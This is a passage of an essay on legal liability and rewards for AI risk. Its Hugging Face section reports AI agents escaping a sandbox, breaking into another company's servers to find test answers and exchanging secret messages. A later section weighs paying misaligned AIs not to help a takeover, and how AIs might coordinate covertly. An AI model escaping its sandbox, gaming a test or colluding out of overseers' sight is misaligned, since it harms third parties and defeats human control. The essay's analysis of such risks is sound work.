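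Weil wants courts to treat the most advanced AI as they treat dynamite and pet tigers. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for any injury it causes, however careful he was. Weil thinks applying this rule to such AI would be a modest extension of existing law, but he doesn't expect judges to make it unprompted.

The punitive damages are harder to get. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely satisfy constitutional due process. In the clinical trial, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is 200 to 1. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to make the change and that legislation was a better route. A statute would also avoid retroactive punishment.

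The courts are reluctant partly because they disagree with Weil about what punitive damages are for. Weil sees them as a price that companies should pay whenever ordinary compensation would deter too little. Many judges and lawyers see them as a way for society to express condemnation, and condemning a company that was not reckless seems wrong to them. This is much the same as the disagreement between deterrence and desert.

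### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had a near miss while testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym and models with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else, and broke into Hugging Face.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the reconstruction by Hugging Face's investigators, who believe the agents guessed that the site might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them instead of solving the problems. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. One flaw in Hugging Face's software exposed passwords and other credentials, and another let the agents run their own code. The only customer content the agents reached was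 five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, several hundred agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages.

The direct harm was small. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls the known loss of data fairly benign but notes reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. That delay is probably the most worrying part, because a company can't stop its agents from attacking someone if it doesn't know they are doing it, and the next target might be a hospital.

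The size of the risk this revealed depends partly on why it happened. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* contrasts two readings. If the agents escaped by themselves, the whole industry has a new problem, but if an engineer set up the sandbox badly, one company made a mistake. Both readings are partly right. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, as Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out, but OpenAI had chosen to run them with fewer safeguards in an insecure sandbox. The agents were also trying to get test answers, a narrow goal.

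Under Weil's formula, a jury would have to quantify this risk. If it decided the test had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, N would be $100 million, and Hugging Face, as the only plaintiff, would receive all of it. If the chance were one in a million, Hugging Face would receive $1 million. It is hard to see what evidence a jury could use to decide which estimate is closer to the truth.

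No such case is under way, because Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. Without the prospect of a large award, the victim of a near miss that did little damage has little reason to go to court. Weil's proposal might have changed Delangue's mind, because large awards attract lawyers who work for a share of them.

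Others have taken legal steps against OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was not itself a victim, filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion. It asked for a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

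California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. When Bonta filed the complaint, no court had tested these claims or made OpenAI pay anything.

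Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Together they would owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions inside and around Hugging Face. The injunction he wants may matter more than the penalties, because it would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

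The recklessness requirement might be easier to meet than Weil assumed. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California also describes a second escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI's systems detected it within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours. A company can plausibly claim that its first accident of this kind surprised it, but that claim is much harder to make about a second.

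### What frontier AI laws penalize

Some states have begun to regulate developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a safety framework, breaks its own framework, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, but some kinds of deception by a model count even if no one is killed or injured.

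New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that don't file the required reports, or that lie in them, can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These fines don't shrink as the danger grows, because a regulator can impose them whether or not AI eventually goes well. But they mostly punish secrecy, and neither law limits how much risk a company may take. A developer could announce that its next system had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, follow its published procedures and release it.

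### Luck and blame

The problem of blame for risk is usually called moral luck, after two 1976 papers of that title by the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagined a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself terribly, and so will everyone else. If no child appears, he has only skipped a brake check. He was equally careless in both cases, and he had no control over the child. Nagel thought we are committed both to judging people only for what they control and to judging the two cases differently, and he offered no way to reconcile these commitments.

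Williams discussed a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to make great art in Tahiti. Williams argued that only success could justify the painter's choice to himself, and that even success might not justify it to the family. An executive who put humanity at risk and avoided disaster is in a similar position. She may feel vindicated, but the people she endangered can still object that she had no right to take the risk.

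Rowan agrees with them that good luck should not excuse anyone. But the proposal can't treat the lucky and the unlucky alike. If two executives in two possible worlds take the same gamble, Rowan would punish the one whose gamble ended well, while the other would die unpunished along with everyone else. People usually respond to moral luck in the opposite way, by blaming the unlucky person more.

Penalties for near misses also depend on luck. Two companies can take the same risk, and only one may have agents that break into somebody's server. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that this kind of inequality could be fair. Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the only difference is that one attacker missed. Lewis compared this to a lottery in which everyone who tries to kill runs the same risk of the heavier sentence. Weil's damages work roughly this way. Both companies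 expect to pay the same amount when they take the risk, although only one ends up paying.

### Sincere disagreement about the risk

Suppose two executives release equally dangerous systems. Alice thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and Ben thinks catastrophe is science fiction. A court that judged people by what they believed would find Alice reckless and Ben innocent. That would reward executives for not thinking about the danger and for firing anyone who wrote it down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This standard would count their signatures against them and favor rivals who had dismissed the risk.

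Weil's standard avoids this by using the risk that a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated. But reasonable people disagree widely. If qualified experts put the risk of a system anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, a jury could choose any figure in that range, and damages at the top would be a hundred times those at the bottom.

For punishment, rather than damages, it seems fairer to use the lowest estimate of the risk that a reasonable person could have held. If the release was indefensible even on that estimate, Ben's skepticism doesn't excuse him. If it wasn't, he took one side of an open question, and imprisoning him would punish him for being wrong. A court could also examine his conduct without settling the probability. Ben may sincerely think the danger is imaginary, but if he deleted test results that suggested otherwise, he knew that other people would want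 to see them.

### Dividing up a percentage point

Even if everyone agreed that a company had raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, somebody would have to decide how much each person contributed. If it has 1,000 employees and each bears an equal share, each is responsible for a thousandth of a percentage point, or 80,000 expected deaths. But if the company could have replaced any of them within a month, each made almost no difference.

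Measuring each person's responsibility by the difference they made can give totals larger or smaller than the risk that was added. Suppose a release needs the approval of both the chief executive and the head of engineering, and raises the risk by 10 points. Either could have prevented it, so each is responsible for all 10 points, and together they account for 20. Now suppose two companies are about to release the same dangerous system, and the risk will rise by 10 points whether one or both release it. Neither company makes a difference given the other's release, so together they account for none of the 10 points.

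The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide such totals, averages what each party would add over every order in which the parties could have joined. It gives each party 5 points in both examples. This seems fair for two executives, but calculating it requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of people missing, which is hopeless for an industry of thousands.

Indirect effects make this harder still. Weil thinks Meta's release of Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, may have helped other developers catch up and could have pushed the leading companies to hurry. If one of them then carelessly released a system that hurt people, nobody could plausibly sue Meta, even though its decision had raised the risk. Courts limit liability this way partly because the later company made its own choice. Rowan's test has no such limit, because it depends only on whether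 someone lowered the chance of a good outcome.

Many acts also raise the risk in one way and lower it in another. Suppose a researcher invents a method for making AI systems follow instructions. It lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points because the systems behave better, but raises it by 3 because they become more profitable and companies build them faster. She might be answerable for all 3 points or only for the net increase of 1. The net figure seems right if she could not have produced the benefit without the harm. If she could have avoided most of the harm, for instance by sharing the method only with safety teams, the benefit doesn't excuse it.

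OpenAI's test is a real example. Companies need to know whether their models can break into other people's computers, and finding out means letting capable models try. A heavy penalty for accidents during testing might lead companies to test less, which would make everyone less safe. But OpenAI could have kept the benefit of its test and avoided most of the danger by using a sandbox with no way out.

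### Sentences when the stakes are astronomical

If punishment should be proportionate to expected deaths, the sentences become absurd. Someone who raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be responsible for 80 million expected deaths and, at 20 years for each, would face a sentence of 1.6 billion years. Counting the future generations who would never be born would make it longer. Even someone who raised the risk by one part in 8 billion would have killed one person in expectation, and would deserve the same sentence as a murderer.

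We don't think people who take ordinary risks deserve punishment in proportion to the expected deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the country has about 240 million licensed drivers, so there is one death a year for every 6,000 drivers. If drivers deserved 20 years in prison for each expected death, the average driver should spend about a day in prison every year. Few people would accept this, because driving carefully is reasonable despite the risk. The punishment people deserve depends on whether the risk was justified, what they knew about it and how easily they could have reduced it.

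Expected deaths are therefore a better basis for setting the price of a risk than for setting a prison sentence. A company that pays $80 billion for creating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has covered a cost that would otherwise have fallen on other people, and nobody needs to think its managers wicked. Imprisoning them implies that they are, and the size of the stakes alone can't show this.

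Severe sentences can also remove the deterrent against taking larger risks. If raising the risk by one percentage point already brought life imprisonment, an executive who had done that would face no further penalty for raising it by ten. A workable scale has to reserve its harshest penalties for the worst offences. Most legal systems punish endangering people less severely than killing them, and a court could do the same here, with fines or an industry ban for carelessness and prison for people who hid evidence of a danger they knew about.

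## Rewards paid after success, to people and to AI systems

The proposal in the first section also called for rewarding those who had helped. Rewards avoid some of the problems with punishing people for risk, since nobody has to prove that the recipient was wicked, and an undeserved reward does far less harm than an undeserved prison sentence. But a reward that depends on a good AI outcome goes only to people whose plans worked, so it may encourage people to gamble.

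### Why people might want paying to save the world

*Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, an early LessWrong discussion, includes a suggestion that people who reduce existential risk could arrange for the surviving society to reward them. The arrangement would work a little like a financial instrument that pays out later. It was meant to solve a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits from a good AI outcome, including people who did nothing to bring it about.

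The same person imagined 1,000 activists who together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%, so the average activist adds a hundredth of a percentage point. (The original calculation gives a tenth of this because of a division error.) If ten years of this work cost an activist $500,000 in lost salary, a good AI outcome would have to be worth $5 billion to her for her own improved prospects to make up for the loss. A reward of $25 million would be enough if there were a 20% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance that the survivors then paid her.

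It's unclear what she would spend it on. Another participant asked what a reward could add, since she would get immortality and any virtual experience she could imagine anyway. Presumably it would have to be something that stays scarce, such as land, status or a say in what happens next.

Others doubted that anyone could work out who had helped, and one called the chance of such rewards "very small". A defender replied that the chance is higher among good futures than among futures in general, since societies that reward their helpers are more likely to overcome free riding and survive. This is right only if people expect the reward beforehand, which was the point in dispute. Some activists also said they already gained from the work because they liked the other people who did it. A reward would mostly compensate them for work they would have done anyway.

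### How later societies have treated their benefactors

A retroactive reward is a benefit given for a past act once its value is known, without a prior contract. Large ones have been rare. Charles Darwin and Marie Curie have statues and prizes named after them, but nobody pays their descendants for the discoveries. Thomas Jefferson died deep in debt. Most abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes received only recognition, often after their deaths. Governments have paid Holocaust survivors and the Japanese Americans whom the United States interned, but as compensation to victims rather than rewards to benefactors.

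Governments have sometimes rewarded people after they succeeded. The British Parliament gave Edward Jenner £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807 for developing vaccination. Victorious generals have often received wealth and titles. After the Duke of Marlborough won the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, Queen Anne gave him an estate, and the Treasury began paying for a palace on it. He later fell out of favor, and in 1712 the Treasury stopped paying, leaving the palace unfinished and the builders owed wages.

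The closest precedent for AI is probably the $50,000 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, gave to Vasili Arkhipov's family in 2017. Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He died in 1998 and could not have expected the award.

Optimists answer that past societies were poor and badly informed. After a good AI outcome, generous rewards would cost a tiny share of what people had, and AI systems might be able to find out who had really helped. One LessWrong user thought it about 70% likely that a civilization would spend a decent amount on such rewards after a good outcome. Another replied that employers praise the idea of rewarding good work but don't pay bonuses to people who have already left. Employers pay bonuses so that the rest of the staff will notice, and after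 a good AI outcome there may be no one left to motivate.

Some of the optimists rely on the policy-based decision theories covered in the discussion of Roko's argument, under which it can be rational to reward people who helped because they predicted the reward. But these theories give no reason to reward someone who would have helped anyway, or who had no idea whether a reward would come. Most people who work to prevent a catastrophe are probably in one of these groups. The reason to reward them has to be gratitude or a belief that they deserve it.

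### Dividing resources after a good AI outcome

If very capable AI creates enormous wealth, someone will have to decide who gets it. The rule people expect may affect what they do now. The table compares four such rules.

| How to divide the resources | What the rule encourages now | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| By what people already own, including AI systems | Getting control of AI instead of making it safe | A few owners may use almost everything badly |
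| Equally among everyone alive | Spreading your ideals and having many children who share them | People born later have no say |
| Wherever they do most good, with no preference for people alive now | Little that is good or bad | People alive now may not agree to it |
| By how much good each person did beforehand | Helping | Past benefactors may not go on doing good |

The third rule is less neutral than it looks. Existing people would have a strong reason to stop anyone from building an AI that would decide it could make better use of their atoms. A mixture of the third and fourth rules seems most promising, with a modest share going to benefactors and the rest going wherever it does the most good.

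The fourth rule by itself can reward recklessness. Suppose a selfish founder can go ahead with her own plan, which has a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance that everyone dies. If she stands aside, there is a 15% chance that someone else saves it. Let V be what life in a good future is worth to her, and R the extra reward for saving the world herself. Going ahead is worth 0.10(V + R) to her, and standing aside is worth 0.15V. She goes ahead if R is more than half of V, although this raises the chance that everyone dies from 85% to 90%.

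One remedy is to cap the reward, so that anyone in the most helpful 1% of people gets about as much as whoever saved the world. If standing aside also puts her in that group, she gets R either way, so she prefers the 15% chance.

### Selling a good result to investors

People who need money for a project now can't wait for a reward that may come in twenty years. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by letting investors fund the project now and wait for the reward themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, both made early proposals of this kind.

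Scott Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*, explains impact markets with a plan to end malaria in Senegal that costs $1 million and would bring $5 million of benefits. The founder pays for the work by selling investors a certificate for the project's impact. If the project succeeds, a charitable foundation buys the certificate from the investors for $5 million. If it fails, the investors lose their $1 million and the foundation pays nothing. The foundation's payment is retroactive funding, but it need not be a purely retroactive reward, since a funder may announce beforehand what sort of results it wants to buy.

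The foundation only has to judge what worked, which is usually easier than predicting what will. Alexander supposes that malaria projects cost $1 million each and a quarter of them succeed. A foundation that chose among them blindly would spend $4 million for each success, while an investor whose picks succeed half the time would spend $2 million. Both are better off if the foundation pays the investor anything between those amounts for each success.

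The scheme works best for projects with a low chance of success. In *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, the Impact Markets team, which was building a marketplace for certificates, considers a $1 million project that a funder thinks has a 10% chance of success and an investor thinks has a 20% chance. The funder could pay up to $10 million for a success, since it would otherwise expect to back ten such projects to get one. At that price, the investor expects to get $2 million back. But if the funder puts the chance at 99% and the investor at 99.5%, the funder will pay only about $10,000 extra to avoid the risk, while an investor with other uses for her money wants at least $100,000 extra.

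Funders can also form a chain. A company that will be rich only if its product succeeds could promise to spend part of its fortune on certificates held by earlier funders, so that those funders can afford to buy more from investors now. Similarly, someone who expects to be rich after a good AI outcome could promise to be the last buyer.

Such a long chain has to offer very high returns. An investor who can earn 30% a year elsewhere will wait at most a little under nine years for a tenfold return. Even at 10% a year, $1 million invested elsewhere would grow to about $4.2 million in 15 years. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that anyone will buy certificates after a good AI outcome, hers would have to sell for about $21 million to match that. She can ignore the chance of disaster, because her other investments would be worthless then too, but this also means she might fund projects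 that make disaster more likely.

### Why the buyers disappeared

The Impact Markets team had received a grant through the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some of the people who distributed money for the Future Fund were also interested in buying certificates. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the team, whose project later became GiveWiki, could not find any more retroactive funders. Investors buy a certificate only if they expect to resell it, so the market could not continue without these funders.

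Some interest remained. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, ran its own experiments with Alexander, and *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs, ACX Grants 2024* reports that four philanthropic funders expressed interest in paying retroactive prizes for one round of his grants. Backers of a winning project could give their share of the prize to charity but could not keep it, so the round was a poor test of whether profit attracts investors.

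Manifund's later retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, still calls such markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but says small trials did not prove their value, because good investors were scarce and the arrangements weren't worth the complication. When its author offered to lead a session on impact markets at a conference about the world after AGI, nobody signed up. He now thinks founders can get many of the same benefits by starting ordinary companies, which have settled rules for dividing ownership. He also suggests, partly as a joke, that the final buyer will probably be God or an aligned superintelligence.

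A reader of the retrospective objected that most of the work funders paid for would have happened anyway, and that people have little incentive to work for a payment they aren't confident of getting. Both objections also apply to rewards paid after a good AI outcome, though they concern different people.

### Harmful gambles that pay

The most serious objection to these markets came from Ofer and Cotton-Barratt in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). A certificate can't be worth less than zero, so the certificate of a project that does great harm is worth the same as that of a project that did nothing.

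Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100 million of good or $150 million of harm, so that on average it does $25 million of harm. If a funder pays in full for good results and nobody pays for bad ones, the certificate is still worth $50 million on average, and an investor might buy it for $40 million even if she knows the project is a bad idea.

Short selling, in which people profit when a price falls, would not correct this. Suppose a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificate will sell for $1 million. The certificate is worth $100,000 today, and anyone who shorts it below that price will lose money on average.

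Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on existential risk. An experiment on an AI system or a virus can do lasting damage even if it is never repeated, and a campaign to warn people of a danger can teach someone how to cause it. They apply the same reasoning to the market's founders, who might hope to sell the impact of creating it and would lose little if it did harm, so they want funders to pay for such work only in advance.

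The Impact Markets team replied that prize contests have the same defect and have not routinely caused catastrophes. The team could also hide any certificate or shut down the site. Anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward whatever they like, so a careful market might not add much danger. A reader compared the market to ordinary startups, whose investors also risk only what they put in.

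Cotton-Barratt answered that a startup usually grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and that people can sue it if it hurts them. Ofer added that if a project gets money only because the market exists, then no ordinary charitable funder wanted to support it. The project may have been obscure, or everyone who looked at it may have thought it was dangerous. Experience with prizes is reassuring about most fields, but less so about AI, where a single bad result might be irreversible.

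### Whether a penalty is the only repair

The most direct fix is to make people pay for harm. One reader suggested that anyone who wants a retroactive payment should first put down a deposit, which a funder could destroy if the project did more harm than good. Others suggested deducting the loss from the person's rewards for other projects, or requiring insurance. The alternative is to pay for a project's expected value, judged by what people knew when it began. The next table shows the average payment under several rules for the harmful gamble and for a worthwhile one, which has an even chance of doing $100 million of good or $50 million of harm.

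| | Harmful gamble ($ million) | Worthwhile gamble ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the world | −25 | 25 |
| Pay only for good results | 50 | 50 |
| Also take a $150 million deposit after any harm | −25 | −25 |
| Also charge for the actual harm | −25 | 25 |
| Pay the lower of expected and actual value, but never less than zero | 0 | 12.5 |
| Pay the expected value whatever happens, but never less than zero | 0 | 25 |

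A fixed deposit stops both the harmful gamble and the worthwhile one. Charging for the actual harm, directly or through insurance, gives the right incentive in both cases, but like ordinary damages, it can't cover extinction. Competition could also undermine penalties, since investors might prefer a market that didn't require deposits. One reader doubted this because charitable buyers would avoid such a market.

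The last two rows show that a penalty isn't the only fix. If funders pay for expected value, the harmful gamble earns nothing, so investors have no reason to fund it. The Impact Markets team proposed paying roughly the lower of expected and actual value, so that a project had to look good both before and after it happened. That rule pays too little for worthwhile gambles, because they earn nothing when they fail. Paying the expected value whatever happens creates the right incentives but loses the main attraction of certificates, because the funder must again estimate what would probably have happened instead of simply buying what worked.

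Hindsight makes this estimate harder. The harmful gamble has a 50% chance of success and would break even at 60%. Someone who remembers the chance as 70% after it has worked will value the gamble at $25 million. Supporters reply that funders can guard against a bias they know about. But informed people still disagree about whether founding OpenAI was a good bet, even though they have had years to think about it.

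A superintelligent judge could make a different mistake. Suppose a company releases an untested system that turns out to be safe because of a feature nobody understood. The judge understands the feature, so it may conclude that the release was nearly certain to go well. To avoid rewarding the company for its ignorance, the judge would have to assess the decision by the evidence the company had at the time. Gabriel Weil asks juries to make much the same judgment when they set damages for AI risks.

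A market also has more than one buyer, and the price depends on whoever is willing to pay most, so careful funders can't lower it by refusing to buy. Suppose ten funders all try to pay only for expected value, but each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled by the harmful gamble's success. The chance that at least one is fooled is 65%, so the certificate is still worth about $33 million.

Caps are cruder but don't need an accurate estimate. If nobody can earn more than $30 million from a project, the harmful gamble pays $15 million on average. That is still better than earning nothing, but an investor who could back a project certain to do $30 million of good would now choose that project. Funders can also pay people an ordinary salary in advance. This gives nobody a reason to gamble, but the funder has to pick the projects.

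### Offers to AI systems that do not share human goals

People could also reward AI systems for helping. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes this for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Such an AI might help other AI systems seize power if it expected to benefit. People could give it a reason not to by promising it a share of a good future.

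The proposal makes two main offers. After a good AI outcome, people would find out which misaligned systems had cooperated when they could have helped a takeover, and give them a huge amount of whatever they wanted. The second offer is for systems that care only about the near future. Any system that admitted to wanting power over humans, or to wanting to help other AIs take over, would immediately receive a smaller reward. Developers might spend money on a cause it cared about, or let it run slowly on a secure computer as a kind of retirement, but they would not give it resources it could use to seize power. This offer resembles the amnesty for executives who come forward.

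Developers already shape AI behavior by rewarding it during training, but this works only for behavior they can detect. If they rewarded systems for admitting to hidden goals, they would teach every system to claim that it had some. An offer of later payment instead relies on the goals the system already has. It can also apply to acts that nobody notices at the time, as long as someone can identify them later.

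A simple formula shows how large the offer has to be. Let T be the value to the AI of a takeover, and C the value of the compensation. Let p be the chance that humans stay in control if the AI works against them, and d the amount by which its cooperation would raise that chance. If humans win after it has worked against them, it gets nothing. It does better to cooperate if

Cp > (T − C)d,

which is the same as C > Td/(p + d).

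If T is 100 and a system could lower humans' chance of success from 70% to 65%, the offer must be worth about 7. If the system could lower that chance from 90% to 40%, the offer must be worth about 56. The offer can therefore be smallest when a system is too weak to matter much by itself and when people have other defenses.

The AI's trust in people matters as much as the sum. If the first system thinks there is a one-in-five chance that people will pay, they have to offer it 33 instead of 7. Rival AIs might make offers too. If the first system could expect an extra 20 for helping a successful takeover, people would have to offer about 15, even if it trusted them completely.

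These values measure what the AI wants. An AI that wanted $1 trillion worth of something might be satisfied with $1 trillion after a good outcome, and in that case it would gain nothing more by taking over the world. An AI that always wanted more, and valued a second galaxy as much as the first, would be much harder to dissuade with a reward.

Under one generous version, an AI that lowered the risk of catastrophe by x percentage points would receive x% of all future resources. People might accept this, since most of them would be better off with half of the future for certain than with an even chance of having it all or dying. The proposal's preferred rule is more modest. It would give the AI enough to make cooperation comfortably worthwhile, provided that the deal also benefits people.

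Both rules pay more to more dangerous systems. An AI that has made itself harder to control can demand a larger share, which starts to look like protection money. The proposal would subtract any danger the AI had created itself when setting the payment, but a hostile system would still oddly be paid more than a friendly one that did the same work. A friendly system might also pretend to be hostile to direct a payment to a good cause.

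### Whether an AI would believe the promise

People who have won may not want to hand over resources to a machine that once wanted to overthrow them. The proposal gives several reasons to think they would pay anyway: payment would be very cheap by then, many of those who made the promise might still be alive, and keeping it would be right. But a different group might be in power, or people might have changed so much that they no longer cared.

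People who promise these rewards can make the offer more believable by putting it in writing, setting money aside and publishing the details where AI systems will read them. They can also pay the first systems that admit to having hostile goals, and promptly look for earlier ones that cooperated. These small payments give them a record of keeping promises, and so a reputation to lose. An AI may still suspect a trick, because developers often test their systems in invented situations and it can't easily tell a real offer from a test.

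The AI might find other AIs even harder to trust than people. A system about as capable as a person can talk to people openly and observe whether they keep their word. But it knows very little about a future AI that might take over, and that AI may have no interest in rewarding it. Two systems much more capable than people, which can take over by working together, are a harder problem because they might communicate secretly or change their own code to bind themselves to a bargain.

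People could also promise to run many simulations of the moment at which an AI decides whether to cooperate, and to reward the simulated AI if it does. The AI then can't be sure whether it is in a simulation. Suppose the system that needed an offer of 56 thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in one, where cooperating is certain to bring the reward. An offer of about 5 would then be enough, because the system sees only a 10% chance that cooperating means giving up a real takeover. But hostile AIs could also run simulations and offer rewards for the opposite choice.

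Some people extend this idea to an AI that has already taken over. People in a world where AI went well could simulate AIs that seem to have taken over, and reward those that leave humanity alive. A real AI that had taken over might then spare people in case it was in one of these simulations, since it would give up very little by leaving them one planet. It would be risky to rely on this, because it works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously, wants something the simulators can provide, and expects them to reward mercy rather than something else.

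The proposal's author argues for it strongly to provoke disagreement, and guesses that it is 100 to 1,000 times less important than aligning AI. That ranking seems reasonable. The offers would be most useful with systems of roughly human ability, which could do a lot of safety research but could not take over by themselves.

### How promises differ from threats

A threat costs most when it fails, because the threatener then has to punish people, while a promised reward costs most when it works, because everyone who helps has to be paid. In the example used for Roko's donors, each person who complied contributed $50,000, and punishing each person who didn't cost $10,000. The table compares that threat with a reward of $10,000 for each person who helps, assuming that 100 people hear about it and that the same number respond to either.

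| People who help | Net gain with the threat | Net gain with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$400,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 90 | $4,400,000 | $3,600,000 |

Threats cost less than rewards when almost everyone complies, as with laws against murder, but rewards cost less when few people respond, which is more likely when the payment is distant and uncertain. A reward also goes to people who would have helped without it. If 28 of the 30 helpers would have helped anyway, the promise costs $300,000 and brings in only $100,000 of extra help.

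A promised reward also leaves people who ignore it no worse off. Being able to reward someone doesn't lower her minmax payoff, so it doesn't create the very bad equilibria that Neal feared from punishment. She has no reason to fight the promiser or to avoid learning about the offer. Promises can still do harm, since a bribe may persuade her to do something terrible, and people will try to claim rewards they didn't earn.

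The difference matters for Aster and Birch, the two imaginary AI companies that started to race when each threatened to punish the other for losing. Without threats, winning was worth 100 to Aster, losing was worth 40 and a disaster was worth −100. Suppose the companies now agree that the winner will give the loser 20. Being careful is still worth 70, because Aster has an even chance of getting 80 or 60. Racing is now worth

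0.9 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60) − 0.1 × 100 = 56.6,

down from 63.8. Sharing the prize makes caution more attractive because it reduces what a company can gain by winning.

The winner might refuse to hand over the 20, since the race would already be over. To avoid depending on its goodwill, the companies could exchange shares now, so that each already owns part of the other when one of them wins. Antitrust law might block the exchange, and the shares are useful only if the winner still respects property rights. But this is easier than committing to punish someone, because courts enforce contracts to pay but not private threats.

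People who are promised a reward will also complain if they aren't paid, whereas offenders who escape punishment keep quiet. The prospect of complaints helps keep promisers honest. But an AI that its developers have deleted can neither complain nor collect, so anyone who promises an AI a reward should at least keep a copy of the AI.
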